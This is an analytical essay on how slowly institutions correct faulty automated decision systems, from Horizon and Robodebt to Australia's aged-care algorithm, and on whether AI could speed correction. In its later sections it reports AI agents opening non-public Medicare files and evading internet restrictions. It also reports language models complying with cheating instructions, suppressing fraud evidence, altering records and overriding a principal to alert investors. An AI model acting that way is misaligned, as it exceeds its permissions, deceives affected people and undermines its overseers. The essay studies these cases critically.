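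An experienced assessor with the power to override the automated result could catch some of these mistakes, but the government removed that power against expert advice. Aged Care Guide reported from a Senate hearing that providers and consumer advocates had no say in the removal. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what the government had turned it into.

Overrides also help find faults, because each one records that a trained person looked at a case and disagreed with the algorithm. If assessors had changed 3% of all results but 20% of those for people with motor neurone disease, which can progress very fast, the department could have seen within weeks that the rules handled that disease badly. Without overrides it had to rely on complaints, and people who are seriously ill may not have the energy to complain. The charity MND Australia complained on their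 behalf in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (April 2026), calling the system "not just flawed" for people with the disease.

### Complaints and reviews

Assessors, providers and families criticised the results from the first day, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. On 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", as Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. Rae said the algorithm did not replace assessors. Workers disputed this in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026), and they were right on the main point, because an assessor who disagreed with the funding level could do nothing about it.

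The department knew about the objection by then. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an email headed "Dot points on override", marked as highly important, that its assessment staff forwarded on 20 February. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties also signed an open letter calling for the return of human oversight.

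By about April, some 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed 132 (59%) of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or changed. The error rate across all assessments is probably lower, because people who ask for a review are likely to have better reasons than those who don't. The withdrawals are hard to interpret, because some people may have got what they wanted in another way and others may have given up or become too ill to continue. Still, when reviewers change more than half of the decisions they rule on, the department has good reason to check the ones that nobody challenged.

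The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April, after hundreds of complaints. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported critics' objection that he was examining the complaints rather than the algorithm itself. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the investigation in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), but also called for human oversight and accessible reviews. The gap the critics identified was real, and it remained when the Ombudsman reported.

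### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026, almost a year after the launch. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and made ten recommendations. According to Orange City Life, he wrote that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal rules and might still not understand them. He thought a reasonable person would not be confident that the system was fair and consistent.

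He also criticized the department's oversight. It had not enforced the quality checks in its contracts with assessment companies or verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. An assessor without the right training may enter wrong answers, which would lead to the wrong funding even if the algorithm's rules were perfect. The department had also made too little use of complaints to detect problems, according to the French-language site SocialMag. One family had complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten or eleven months despite considerable needs.

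Anderson showed that the department lacked adequate evidence for trusting the tool and had left assessors unable to correct it. He did not measure how often its results were medically wrong, so the tool could still turn out to be right for most people. He recommended an independent clinical evaluation to find out.

The department defended the tool by saying it had tested it thoroughly, citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that these trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may also explain why Aged Care Guide reported that the algorithm had no trial before its launch. Testing a questionnaire shows whether people can answer it, but not whether a later set of rules turns the answers into the right amount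 of care.

The department also argued that it needs a standard method to share out limited aged-care funding consistently and fairly. This is a reasonable argument for an algorithm, because two assessors may judge the same person differently, and an assessor facing a distressed family may find it hard to say no. It is a weaker argument for removing the override, because the department could have required written reasons for each override and checked a sample of them. That would have limited inconsistency and still let assessors correct obvious mistakes.

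The shortage of money is also disputed. One MP told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, which summarises an ABC report. Rae attributed the underspend to providers' limited capacity. If he is right, the unspent money could not have bought much more care that year, whatever the algorithm's output.

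### Partial remedies

On 6 October, 20 days before Anderson reported, the department published information about the funding algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but did not yet know whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. To test this, an expert could apply the published rules by hand to a person's answers and compare the result with the funding level in that person's letter. If the two differ or the rules leave out a step, the published information explains the method but does not let experts check it.

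The government has also promised a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. UA.News reports that a procedure for assessors to refer mistakes to the department was announced in July, while SocialMag reports that a strengthened review was announced on 16 October. Anderson doubted that the July procedure was enough and wanted the law changed so that assessors could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

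A Senate committee agreed with Anderson about the override. In an interim report with 19 recommendations, it called for changing the law to permit human intervention at the point of assessment. Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimated people's needs. The committee extended its inquiry by a year, to November 2027, and its Labor members withheld comment until the final report.

An override during the assessment corrects an error sooner than a review afterwards, which matters because these people are old and often ill. Before the reforms, the average wait for an assessment outside hospital was already 53.5 days, according to ANAO. Figures from early 2026 showed that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting for their Support at Home funding. Those deaths do not show that the algorithm misjudged anyone, but a correction that takes another few months will come too late for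 some people.

Assessors detected the errors and attributed them to the algorithm almost immediately, because they could see the person and the result side by side. Aggregating the complaints took about five months, until the Ombudsman began investigating them as a group. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, have still only partly acknowledged the problem. When Anderson's report came out, they conceded that "the assessment system isn't always getting it right", and they have commissioned an independent review that should report in the first half of 2027. But they have not accepted that assessors need the override back. The first promised remedy will arrive 14 months after the launch.

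### Australian reform since Robodebt

In 2023 the royal commission made two recommendations that would have helped here. The first was that people affected by automated decisions should have a route to review and an explanation in plain language, and that departments should publish their rules and algorithms. The second was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. Anderson found that the health department had not complied with either. The government announced a plan for rules on automated decisions in July 2026, three years after the commission reported.

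Another failure shows that departments can break the law even with a system they know well. In 2022 Parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system of automated welfare penalties that Deloitte later reviewed. Nobody updated the software to match, so it went on stopping payments incorrectly for over two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* notes that the employment department had developed the legal change itself.

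An AI-assisted audit comparing the software with the statute could have exposed the mismatch on the day the new law took effect. The department paused one group of cancellations in September 2024, after 45 job seekers had lost payments. The government later committed A$44 million to fixing the framework's known problems, much of it for human decision-makers who would consider people's circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

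The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?*, published in September 2025, began with one man's complaint and argued that agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. Two months later, the aged-care tool went live without an override.

By June 2026 the opposition's health spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, had introduced a private member's bill to restore the override. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to older people to explain how the department had used the tool, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a reassessment. The right to ask for a reassessment matters most for remedy, because restoring the override alone would help only people assessed in the future. Ruston accused the government of ignoring the lessons of Robodebt, though her own party was in power when Robodebt ran. Politicians seem more willing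 to acknowledge a faulty system when their opponents are responsible for it.

### A learned model for Dutch childcare benefits

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used nationality as a risk factor and that officials received a score without any explanation of what had raised it. An official who knew only that a parent's score was high had little reason to look for a fault in the model.

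The worst harm came from the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law; the scores did not themselves cancel anyone's benefit. If a parent received €10,000 in benefits but could not prove that she had paid her own €500 share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Such decisions got tens of thousands of families into trouble, and officials treated many of them as fraudsters.

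The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 for wrongly stopping benefits to more than 200 families. That criticism concerned a separate fraud investigation, so it did not attribute the harm to the model. The highest administrative court kept upholding the harsh reading of the law until October 2019. In July 2020 the data protection regulator concluded that the authority's use of nationality was discriminatory and unlawful, and the authority stopped using the model that year. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, but compensation took years longer.

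The model's opacity probably delayed the discovery of its role, since neither parents nor the officials checking their files could see that nationality had raised a score. But opacity cannot explain most of the delay in helping the families, because everyone involved could see the all-or-nothing rule, and judges had approved it.

### Amsterdam's experiment

Amsterdam knew of the national scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The developers used 15 facts about each applicant and deliberately left out nationality, gender and age. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw jointly reported on Smart Check in 2025, after the city gave them access to the model and its test results.

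Leaving nationality out did not prevent bias, because other facts in the file can correlate with it. Before launch, the developers compared the model's mistakes across groups and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. They reweighted the training cases until most of the difference was gone. In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and was little or no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city dropped it in November 2023.

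All five steps took less than a year from the start of the pilot. The city measured the bias across a whole group of applicants instead of waiting for complaints, so detection and aggregation happened together. Attribution was easy because the city was testing the model and had no reason to suspect the applicants. Acknowledgement was also easy. Nobody had gone to prison or repaid a false debt because of Smart Check, and the caseworkers who had previously chosen whom to investigate still worked there. If the city had used the model for five years and dismissed those caseworkers, dropping it would have meant explaining many wrongful investigations and rebuilding a department.

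The experiment also shows a limit of testing before launch. The tests found one bias, but after an attempted repair, a different bias appeared among new applicants. The city noticed only because it tested again under real conditions.

### UnitedHealth's care predictions

The American insurer UnitedHealth uses nH Predict, a proprietary tool developed by naviHealth, which it bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with past patients to estimate how long that patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In March 2023 the health news site STAT reported that insurers were using such predictions to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. STAT later reported that UnitedHealth's subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length.

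Families of deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed refusals and that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. If those rates applied to 10,000 refusals, 20 people would appeal and 18 would win. The reversals would show that those 18 refusals were wrong, but would give almost no evidence about the 9,980 that nobody appealed. The families described 90% as the tool's error rate, but so few appeals cannot establish the error rate for all refusals.

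UnitedHealth responded that the lawsuit had no merit and that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool helps families and care providers plan what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

UnitedHealth's defence is similar to Rae's defence of the aged-care tool, since both relied on the fact that people took part in the process. Anyone can check Rae's defence against Australian law, which gives assessors no power to change the result. Checking UnitedHealth's requires internal records, which could show how often staff approved longer care than the tool predicted, and what happened to those who did so frequently.

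In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because its plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict was accurate, so the case was still at the attribution step 15 months after it began. A Senate subcommittee had meanwhile reported that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealth refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise fits the families' account, but a stricter policy applied by people could also have caused it.

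### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

None of the systems discussed so far was a capable AI system. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out computer tasks by itself, opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September.

This was a different kind of fault from a wrong debt or funding level, but the five steps still apply. Detection was slow, at one to three months depending on the exact dates. At Horizon and Robodebt, someone who could have reported the fault knew of it before the launch. An agent, by contrast, can take an action nobody planned or expected among many thousands of others, and its developer will not know until a person or a monitoring program examines the record. The government did not hear about the fault for up to two months after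 it was detected.

OpenAI has reacted faster to some faults in its own training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got round an internet restriction on 20 September and OpenAI stopped the affected training run. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much wider pause in training its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. If that is right, OpenAI took considerably longer to respond.

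On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source of the 11–13 July break-in at Hugging Face and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, so OpenAI did not have to find every sign of it alone. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

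OpenAI can pause its own training without anyone's permission, and doing so can protect it from further trouble. Telling a foreign government about an intrusion exposes the company to questions, publicity and perhaps penalties. Part of the delay may also have been ordinary investigation, since it takes time to establish which files an agent opened. There are so few incidents, and the Medicare case is dated only by month, so the comparison cannot show how much of the delay was avoidable.

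On 10 November the Australian government proposed that companies developing the most advanced AI be required to report incidents promptly and let independent evaluators examine their models. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since recommended clear reporting deadlines. The committee would also bar regulators from using certain mandatory disclosures to impose penalties, although regulators could still investigate independently. Companies would then have less reason to keep quiet about incidents, but the proposals are not yet law.

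### The correction times compared

These cases are too few to support an average, and we know about them because a court, an inquiry, a journalist or the institution itself made them public. The dates also mark different kinds of correction, since Amsterdam dropped a pilot, while the British and Dutch governments had to compensate people for years of harm.

Most of the software was simple. Horizon, Robodebt and the aged-care tool ran on rules that people had written, and Smart Check used only 15 facts. The cases therefore provide little direct evidence about capable AI, but they count against the idea that a system's complexity determines how long its faults last. Amsterdam corrected a learned model in months, while Australia still has not restored a human override to a rules-based tool after a year. The Dutch tax authority and Amsterdam both used learned models to look for fraud, and the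 largest difference between them was that Amsterdam measured its model's mistakes before relying on it.

| Case | Start | First warning | Acknowledgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | September 1999 | Before the roll-out | December 2019 | Mass quashing of convictions in May 2024; compensation unfinished |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Legal advice in 2014 | November 2019 | Class-action settlement in November 2020 |
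| Aged-care assessment tool | November 2025 | At launch or earlier | Partial, October 2026 | No override yet; review route due in January 2027 |
| Dutch childcare-benefit model | 2013 | 2017, about wrongly stopped benefits | 2020 | Model withdrawn in 2020; compensation took years longer |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Pilot in 2023 | Tests before the pilot | November 2023 | Dropped in November 2023 |
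| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | In use by 2020 | March 2023, in the press | None; the company denies the claims | None ordered in the February 2025 ruling |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026, when OpenAI learned of it | September 2026, to the government | Not publicly clear |

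## Whether errors found sooner are corrected sooner

AI could find many faults faster than people have, both by examining software and by comparing complaints. The hope that institutions will then correct those faults faster rests on a short argument:

1. Capable AI shortens the time it takes to detect a fault.
2. Correction takes so long mainly because detection is slow.
3. Capable AI therefore shortens correction.

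The results of AI audits support the claim that AI can find errors sooner, at least where the auditor can read the code or the complaints. Finding errors sooner does help correct some failures. The vendor of the American health-risk algorithm, for example, worked on a repair once researchers had found the bias. But in the Horizon and Robodebt cases, people with the power to act received clear warnings and ignored them.

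### Warnings that changed little

In 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to look into subpostmasters' cases. In their interim report of July 2013, the accountants revealed that two bugs had affected 76 branches, but said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office kept repeating the latter finding to its critics. As the accountants saw more files, they grew more critical, particularly of prosecutions that the Post Office had brought without establishing why money seemed to be missing. In March 2015, a month before they finished their last report, the Post Office gave notice to end their contract.

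A more serious warning came from Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions. He learned that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence at Seema Misra's trial, had vouched for Horizon in court without mentioning bugs he knew about. On 15 July 2013 Clarke advised the Post Office that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert witness and must not testify for it again. He added that some people already convicted should have been told about the bugs. The Post Office stopped prosecuting within months and had its lawyers review past cases, but it did not show Clarke's advice to the people it had convicted. Their lawyers first saw it in November 2020, more than seven years later.

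The Post Office could hardly have learned more from an AI audit in July 2013 than it did from Clarke, who had identified the witness, the omission and the legal duty.

Robodebt's administrators received at least two such warnings. The internal advice of 2014 was that averaging did not fit the legislation, yet the proposal sent to ministers early the next year stated that no change in the law was needed. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging could not properly establish a debt. The department never asked for a final version, and the government kept raising averaged debts for another 15 months.

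### How much time faster detection could save

Suppose correcting a fault takes 20 years, including two to detect it. If AI made detection instant and the other steps took as long as before, correction would take 18 years, one-tenth less. Faster detection cannot save more time than detection used to take. For Horizon and Robodebt, that time was roughly zero, because someone knew of the fault before launch.

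The calculation could understate the benefit, because early detection may also make the later steps quicker by making the fault easier to admit. An institution that finds a fault in its first month has convicted nobody and collected few false debts. If a fault harms 500 people a year and compensation costs £10,000 each, admitting it after one year costs £5 million, and after ten years £50 million. After ten years, the managers would also have to explain why they had denied the fault for so long. Amsterdam, for example, dropped its fraud model when the city had little to lose by admitting the fault.

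But admitting the fault would also have done little damage at the start of Horizon and Robodebt, and both went ahead. In the months before a launch, the supplier is waiting for payment and a minister or board is expecting savings, so it can be a bad time to bring unwelcome news.

### Proof that outsiders can use

In a stronger version of the optimistic argument, AI can give proof to people who can force a correction, and can leave records that make it riskier to deny an error. This version does not depend on detection being slow.

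Suppose an institution would lose £100 million by admitting a fault now and £300 million if a court forced it to admit the fault later. Denial is cheaper on average if the chance of losing in court is below one-third. If outsiders have no evidence and that chance is 10%, the expected cost of denial is £30 million. If AI helps them assemble a case and the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost rises to £150 million, which is more than the cost of admitting the fault now.

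The group action led by Alan Bates fits this version well. The Post Office had held out against complaints, journalists and its own accountants, but its defence failed when the claimants used Fujitsu's known error log and incident tickets as evidence. AI could have done much of the claimants' reading in days, but they would still have had to fight to get the documents.

The calculation also treats the institution as a single person. Managers who admit a fault suffer the embarrassment themselves, but if they deny it, the bill falls on their successors and, in a public body, on taxpayers. A manager who expects to leave in three years has little to fear from a court case that will take ten. Personal consequences for Horizon have also come late. In June, six and a half years after the judgment, Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026) reported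 that the general counsel who led the case against the subpostmasters faces a disciplinary referral, which is not a finding of misconduct.

### What subpostmasters reported after the judgment

The High Court published its findings on Horizon's faults in December 2019, but this proof does not seem to have been enough to bring users a large improvement. The polling company YouGov surveyed current subpostmasters for the public inquiry in July and August 2024, and its *Horizon Inquiry* (2024) reports that 57% had experienced unexplained discrepancies in the previous 12 months.

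A discrepancy can be a surplus or a shortfall, though news reports often describe these as shortfalls. On a separate, clearer question about the period since January 2020, 69% reported an unexplained discrepancy. Of this group, 98% had experienced shortfalls, or about two-thirds of everyone who answered.

The survey is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Only 1,015 of the 6,532 subpostmasters invited (16%) took part, and those with problems had more reason to reply. But even if none of those who didn't reply had a discrepancy that year, about 9% of all those invited did. The sums were usually small. Half of those affected put their typical discrepancy below £200, and another 39% put it below £1,000. Cashiers also miscount money, so the survey cannot show how many of these losses came from Horizon.

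The survey shows that subpostmasters still bear the cost of the uncertainty. Of those with discrepancies since 2020, 74% said they had generally resolved them on their own or with the branch's money. Only 16% of subpostmasters were satisfied with their access to the data they needed to dispute a correction to their accounts, and 48% were dissatisfied. The court had established that Horizon could create false losses, but a subpostmaster who was £150 short still could not find out whether Horizon had caused that shortfall.

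The consequences of a shortfall seem to have become less severe. Among 108 respondents whom the Post Office had suspended or threatened with suspension, only 8% said this had happened in the past three years. That probably understates recent suspensions, because YouGov surveyed only current subpostmasters, which excludes anyone who had permanently lost a branch. One respondent had covered a first shortfall with personal money but was suspended when surveyed, according to a comment the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry later published.

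AI could help subpostmasters investigate these losses, which are too small to litigate. Few people would hire a forensic accountant over £150, but a language model could compare a branch's transactions with known faults for a few pence. The Post Office would first have to give subpostmasters the data.

### Choosing not to know

Institutions decide which audits to run, and sometimes they are better off not knowing the result. The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term "strategic ignorance" for creating or exploiting gaps in knowledge to avoid responsibility. Unlike a cover-up, it may involve no damaging document to hide. An official who never ordered an audit can truthfully say that she had no evidence of a fault.

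In August 2010, two months before Misra's trial, Rod Ismay, a senior manager in the Post Office's accounting division, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He warned that any independent review would have to be disclosed in court, and that if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system, its prosecutions would have to stop and past convictions would come into question. For an institution that reasons this way, a cheaper and more accurate audit is more dangerous because it is more likely to find errors.

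Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The tool does not have to pass the audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

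For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The rest may have broken the law, but they may also not use an automated hiring tool or have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and an outsider cannot tell which. Employers have a financial reason not to publish an audit. Fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit that revealed bias could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination claim that costs far more.

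The audits that employers do publish are not very reliable. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for them and had found 116 by early November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's rate is 0.8 of the men's, which just meets a rule of thumb that American regulators use. If another 20 women applied without stating their sex and none advanced, the true ratio is 0.67, but the audit still reports 0.8. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old audit with the new one, which erased the evidence of how long a problem had lasted.

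In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same material.

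The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, so it will continue to see little evidence of non-compliance.

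In an August 2026 report on the city's use of AI, the comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to say which tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city pointed out that its latest annual list documented a record number of tools. A longer list is an improvement, but readers cannot tell from it how many tools the agencies left out.

The best reply to this objection is that AI makes outsiders less dependent on the institution's willingness to look. In an afternoon, a language model could read the careers pages of thousands of employers, or compare 32 published audits with what the law requires. But these checks would not show whether an employer that published nothing was using a screening tool. To settle that, the law could require every large employer to declare in a public register whether it uses one, and make a false declaration an offence.

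Cheap audits also make ignorance harder to excuse. In 2010 the Post Office could have argued that a full review of Horizon would take months and cost a great deal. A department that chose not to test its software for a few thousand pounds would find that harder to justify to a judge. But its lawyers might still advise against testing, as Ismay did, so someone other than the department should have the power to order the test.

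### When AI replaces the staff who objected

Much of what outsiders learned about the two scandals came from employees who objected. Richard Roll worked in Fujitsu's support centre from 2001 to 2004. He told the BBC in 2015, and the High Court in 2019, that engineers could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied. A Fujitsu witness first disputed his account and later accepted much of it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 that the new scheme left out checks staff used to make before raising a debt. The department continued the scheme, but her message later helped the royal commission show what the department's leaders had known.

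If AI systems had done the work of Roll and Taylor, there might have been nobody to object. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports an experiment that suggests this risk is real. The researchers asked people to write instructions for someone else to report ten die rolls on their behalf, with more money for higher numbers. They then gave the instructions to human volunteers and to language models. In a second version, the task was to report earnings, from which the researchers deducted a tax for the Red Cross.

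When the instructions called for outright cheating, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they earned more by complying. The models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Warnings about honesty reduced compliance, and a message explicitly forbidding misreporting worked best when researchers added it to the end of the instruction. In a government office, the person who wants the cheating might also be the one who would have to add that message.

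Other experiments by Köbis and colleagues tested how people behave when they don't have to spell out what they want. When participants reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% when they had to write exact rules for a machine to follow. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. A minister who tells an AI system to recover as much overpaid benefit as possible would likewise never have to ask anyone to break the law.

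These results exaggerate the difference in one way, because the volunteers risked only a few cents by refusing, while an employee may risk a career. Most of the people who knew about Horizon's bugs did not speak up publicly. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, which were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Whether AI models report wrongdoing

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) tested 16 recent models in an invented scenario, and a majority chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits. Some behaved properly, so training can evidently make a difference.

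*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved in opposite ways. The model worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. The accounts held about $217,000, but he told investors there was $180,000 to distribute and had recorded a $35,000 payment to himself as a consulting fee. In one run, the model sent investors the misleading notices, drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet when the founder called it outdated. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

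In another run, the model sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud and told the company's lawyer. It then warned investors not to rely on the figures, although the founder had told it to stop. The researchers were searching for bad behaviour and adjusted their scenarios to find it, so these cases show what can happen but not how often it does. Still, neither an institution nor the public could be sure whether such a model would keep quiet or speak up.

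Models can also report harmless conduct. When Anthropic tested models with Petri, its automated auditing tool, some tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. They seemed to respond more to the pattern of a whistleblowing story than to any harm. Like the false alarms from audits, such reports could make real ones harder to find, and some would wrongly accuse named officials.

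*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers could probably train models to investigate suspicious evidence and report it when appropriate, for example through a company's internal channel. Models that work inside an organisation can already read its files and messages, so they may see evidence that no single employee would. Reporting internally would reduce the damage from false reports, since someone could check them before outsiders heard the accusation.

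But Taylor and, in effect, Clarke used an internal channel, and their warnings reached people who had reasons not to act. After a person had screened out the obvious mistakes, an AI system's reports would also need to go to someone independent, such as an ombudsman.

Another possible advantage of AI over silent employees is the records it leaves. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An AI agent's instructions, and every file it opened, can go into a log that a court can read years later. But a log could be as easy to delete as paper records if the institution holds the only copy. In August 2013 Clarke had to advise the Post Office against destroying minutes of its weekly meetings about Horizon, after hearing that someone had ordered them shredded. Fujitsu had no such control over what Roll remembered, so he could still testify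 15 years after leaving the company.

### Systems that are hard to switch off

An institution may accept that its system is faulty and still be unable to do without it. Suppose 1,000 officers each decide 500 claims a year, and a department replaces 900 of them with software. If it then finds a serious fault and switches the software off, the remaining 100 officers can decide only 50,000 of the year's 500,000 claims. If the department can train 200 new officers a year, it needs five years before it can keep up with new claims, and by then 1.25 million claims are waiting.

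If the fault affects 2% of claims, the software harms 10,000 people a year, but switching it off would leave 450,000 waiting in the first year alone. A minister could reasonably decide to keep it running while engineers look for a fix. She would then have a reason to call the errors rare, and her officials would have less reason to look for more.

Horizon shows how long replacing a system can take even when nobody defends it. The Post Office announced a replacement in May 2022 and planned to introduce it in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*, an account of the inquiry's last hearings in late 2024, reports that the Post Office had asked the Treasury for another £1 billion and then paused the project. One failed attempt to move to a cloud platform had cost £35 million, and a director said the Post Office had gained only a new air-conditioning system from it. Nigel Railton, the chairman,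 blamed the decision to build the replacement in-house and the narrow aim of getting off Horizon. He also thought the project relied too heavily on outside contractors.

AI that writes code could make such a replacement faster and cheaper. It would help less with the problems Railton described, which concerned what the Post Office had decided to build and who was in charge. Quickly replacing faulty software with another AI system may also repeat its errors, because different models often make the same mistakes.

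An institution can often stop the harm without switching the system off. The Post Office stopped prosecuting people on Horizon's figures in 2013, while its branches kept using Horizon to sell stamps. A welfare department could likewise keep paying claims through its software but suspend the refusals and debts it produces until a person has checked them. This costs money if some of the payments are wrong, but it needs far fewer officers than deciding every claim by hand.

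The department could also avoid becoming so dependent by having people decide a random sample of claims. This would help it find faults and keep some of its staff in practice. A 5% sample would be 25,000 claims a year, enough work for 50 officers.
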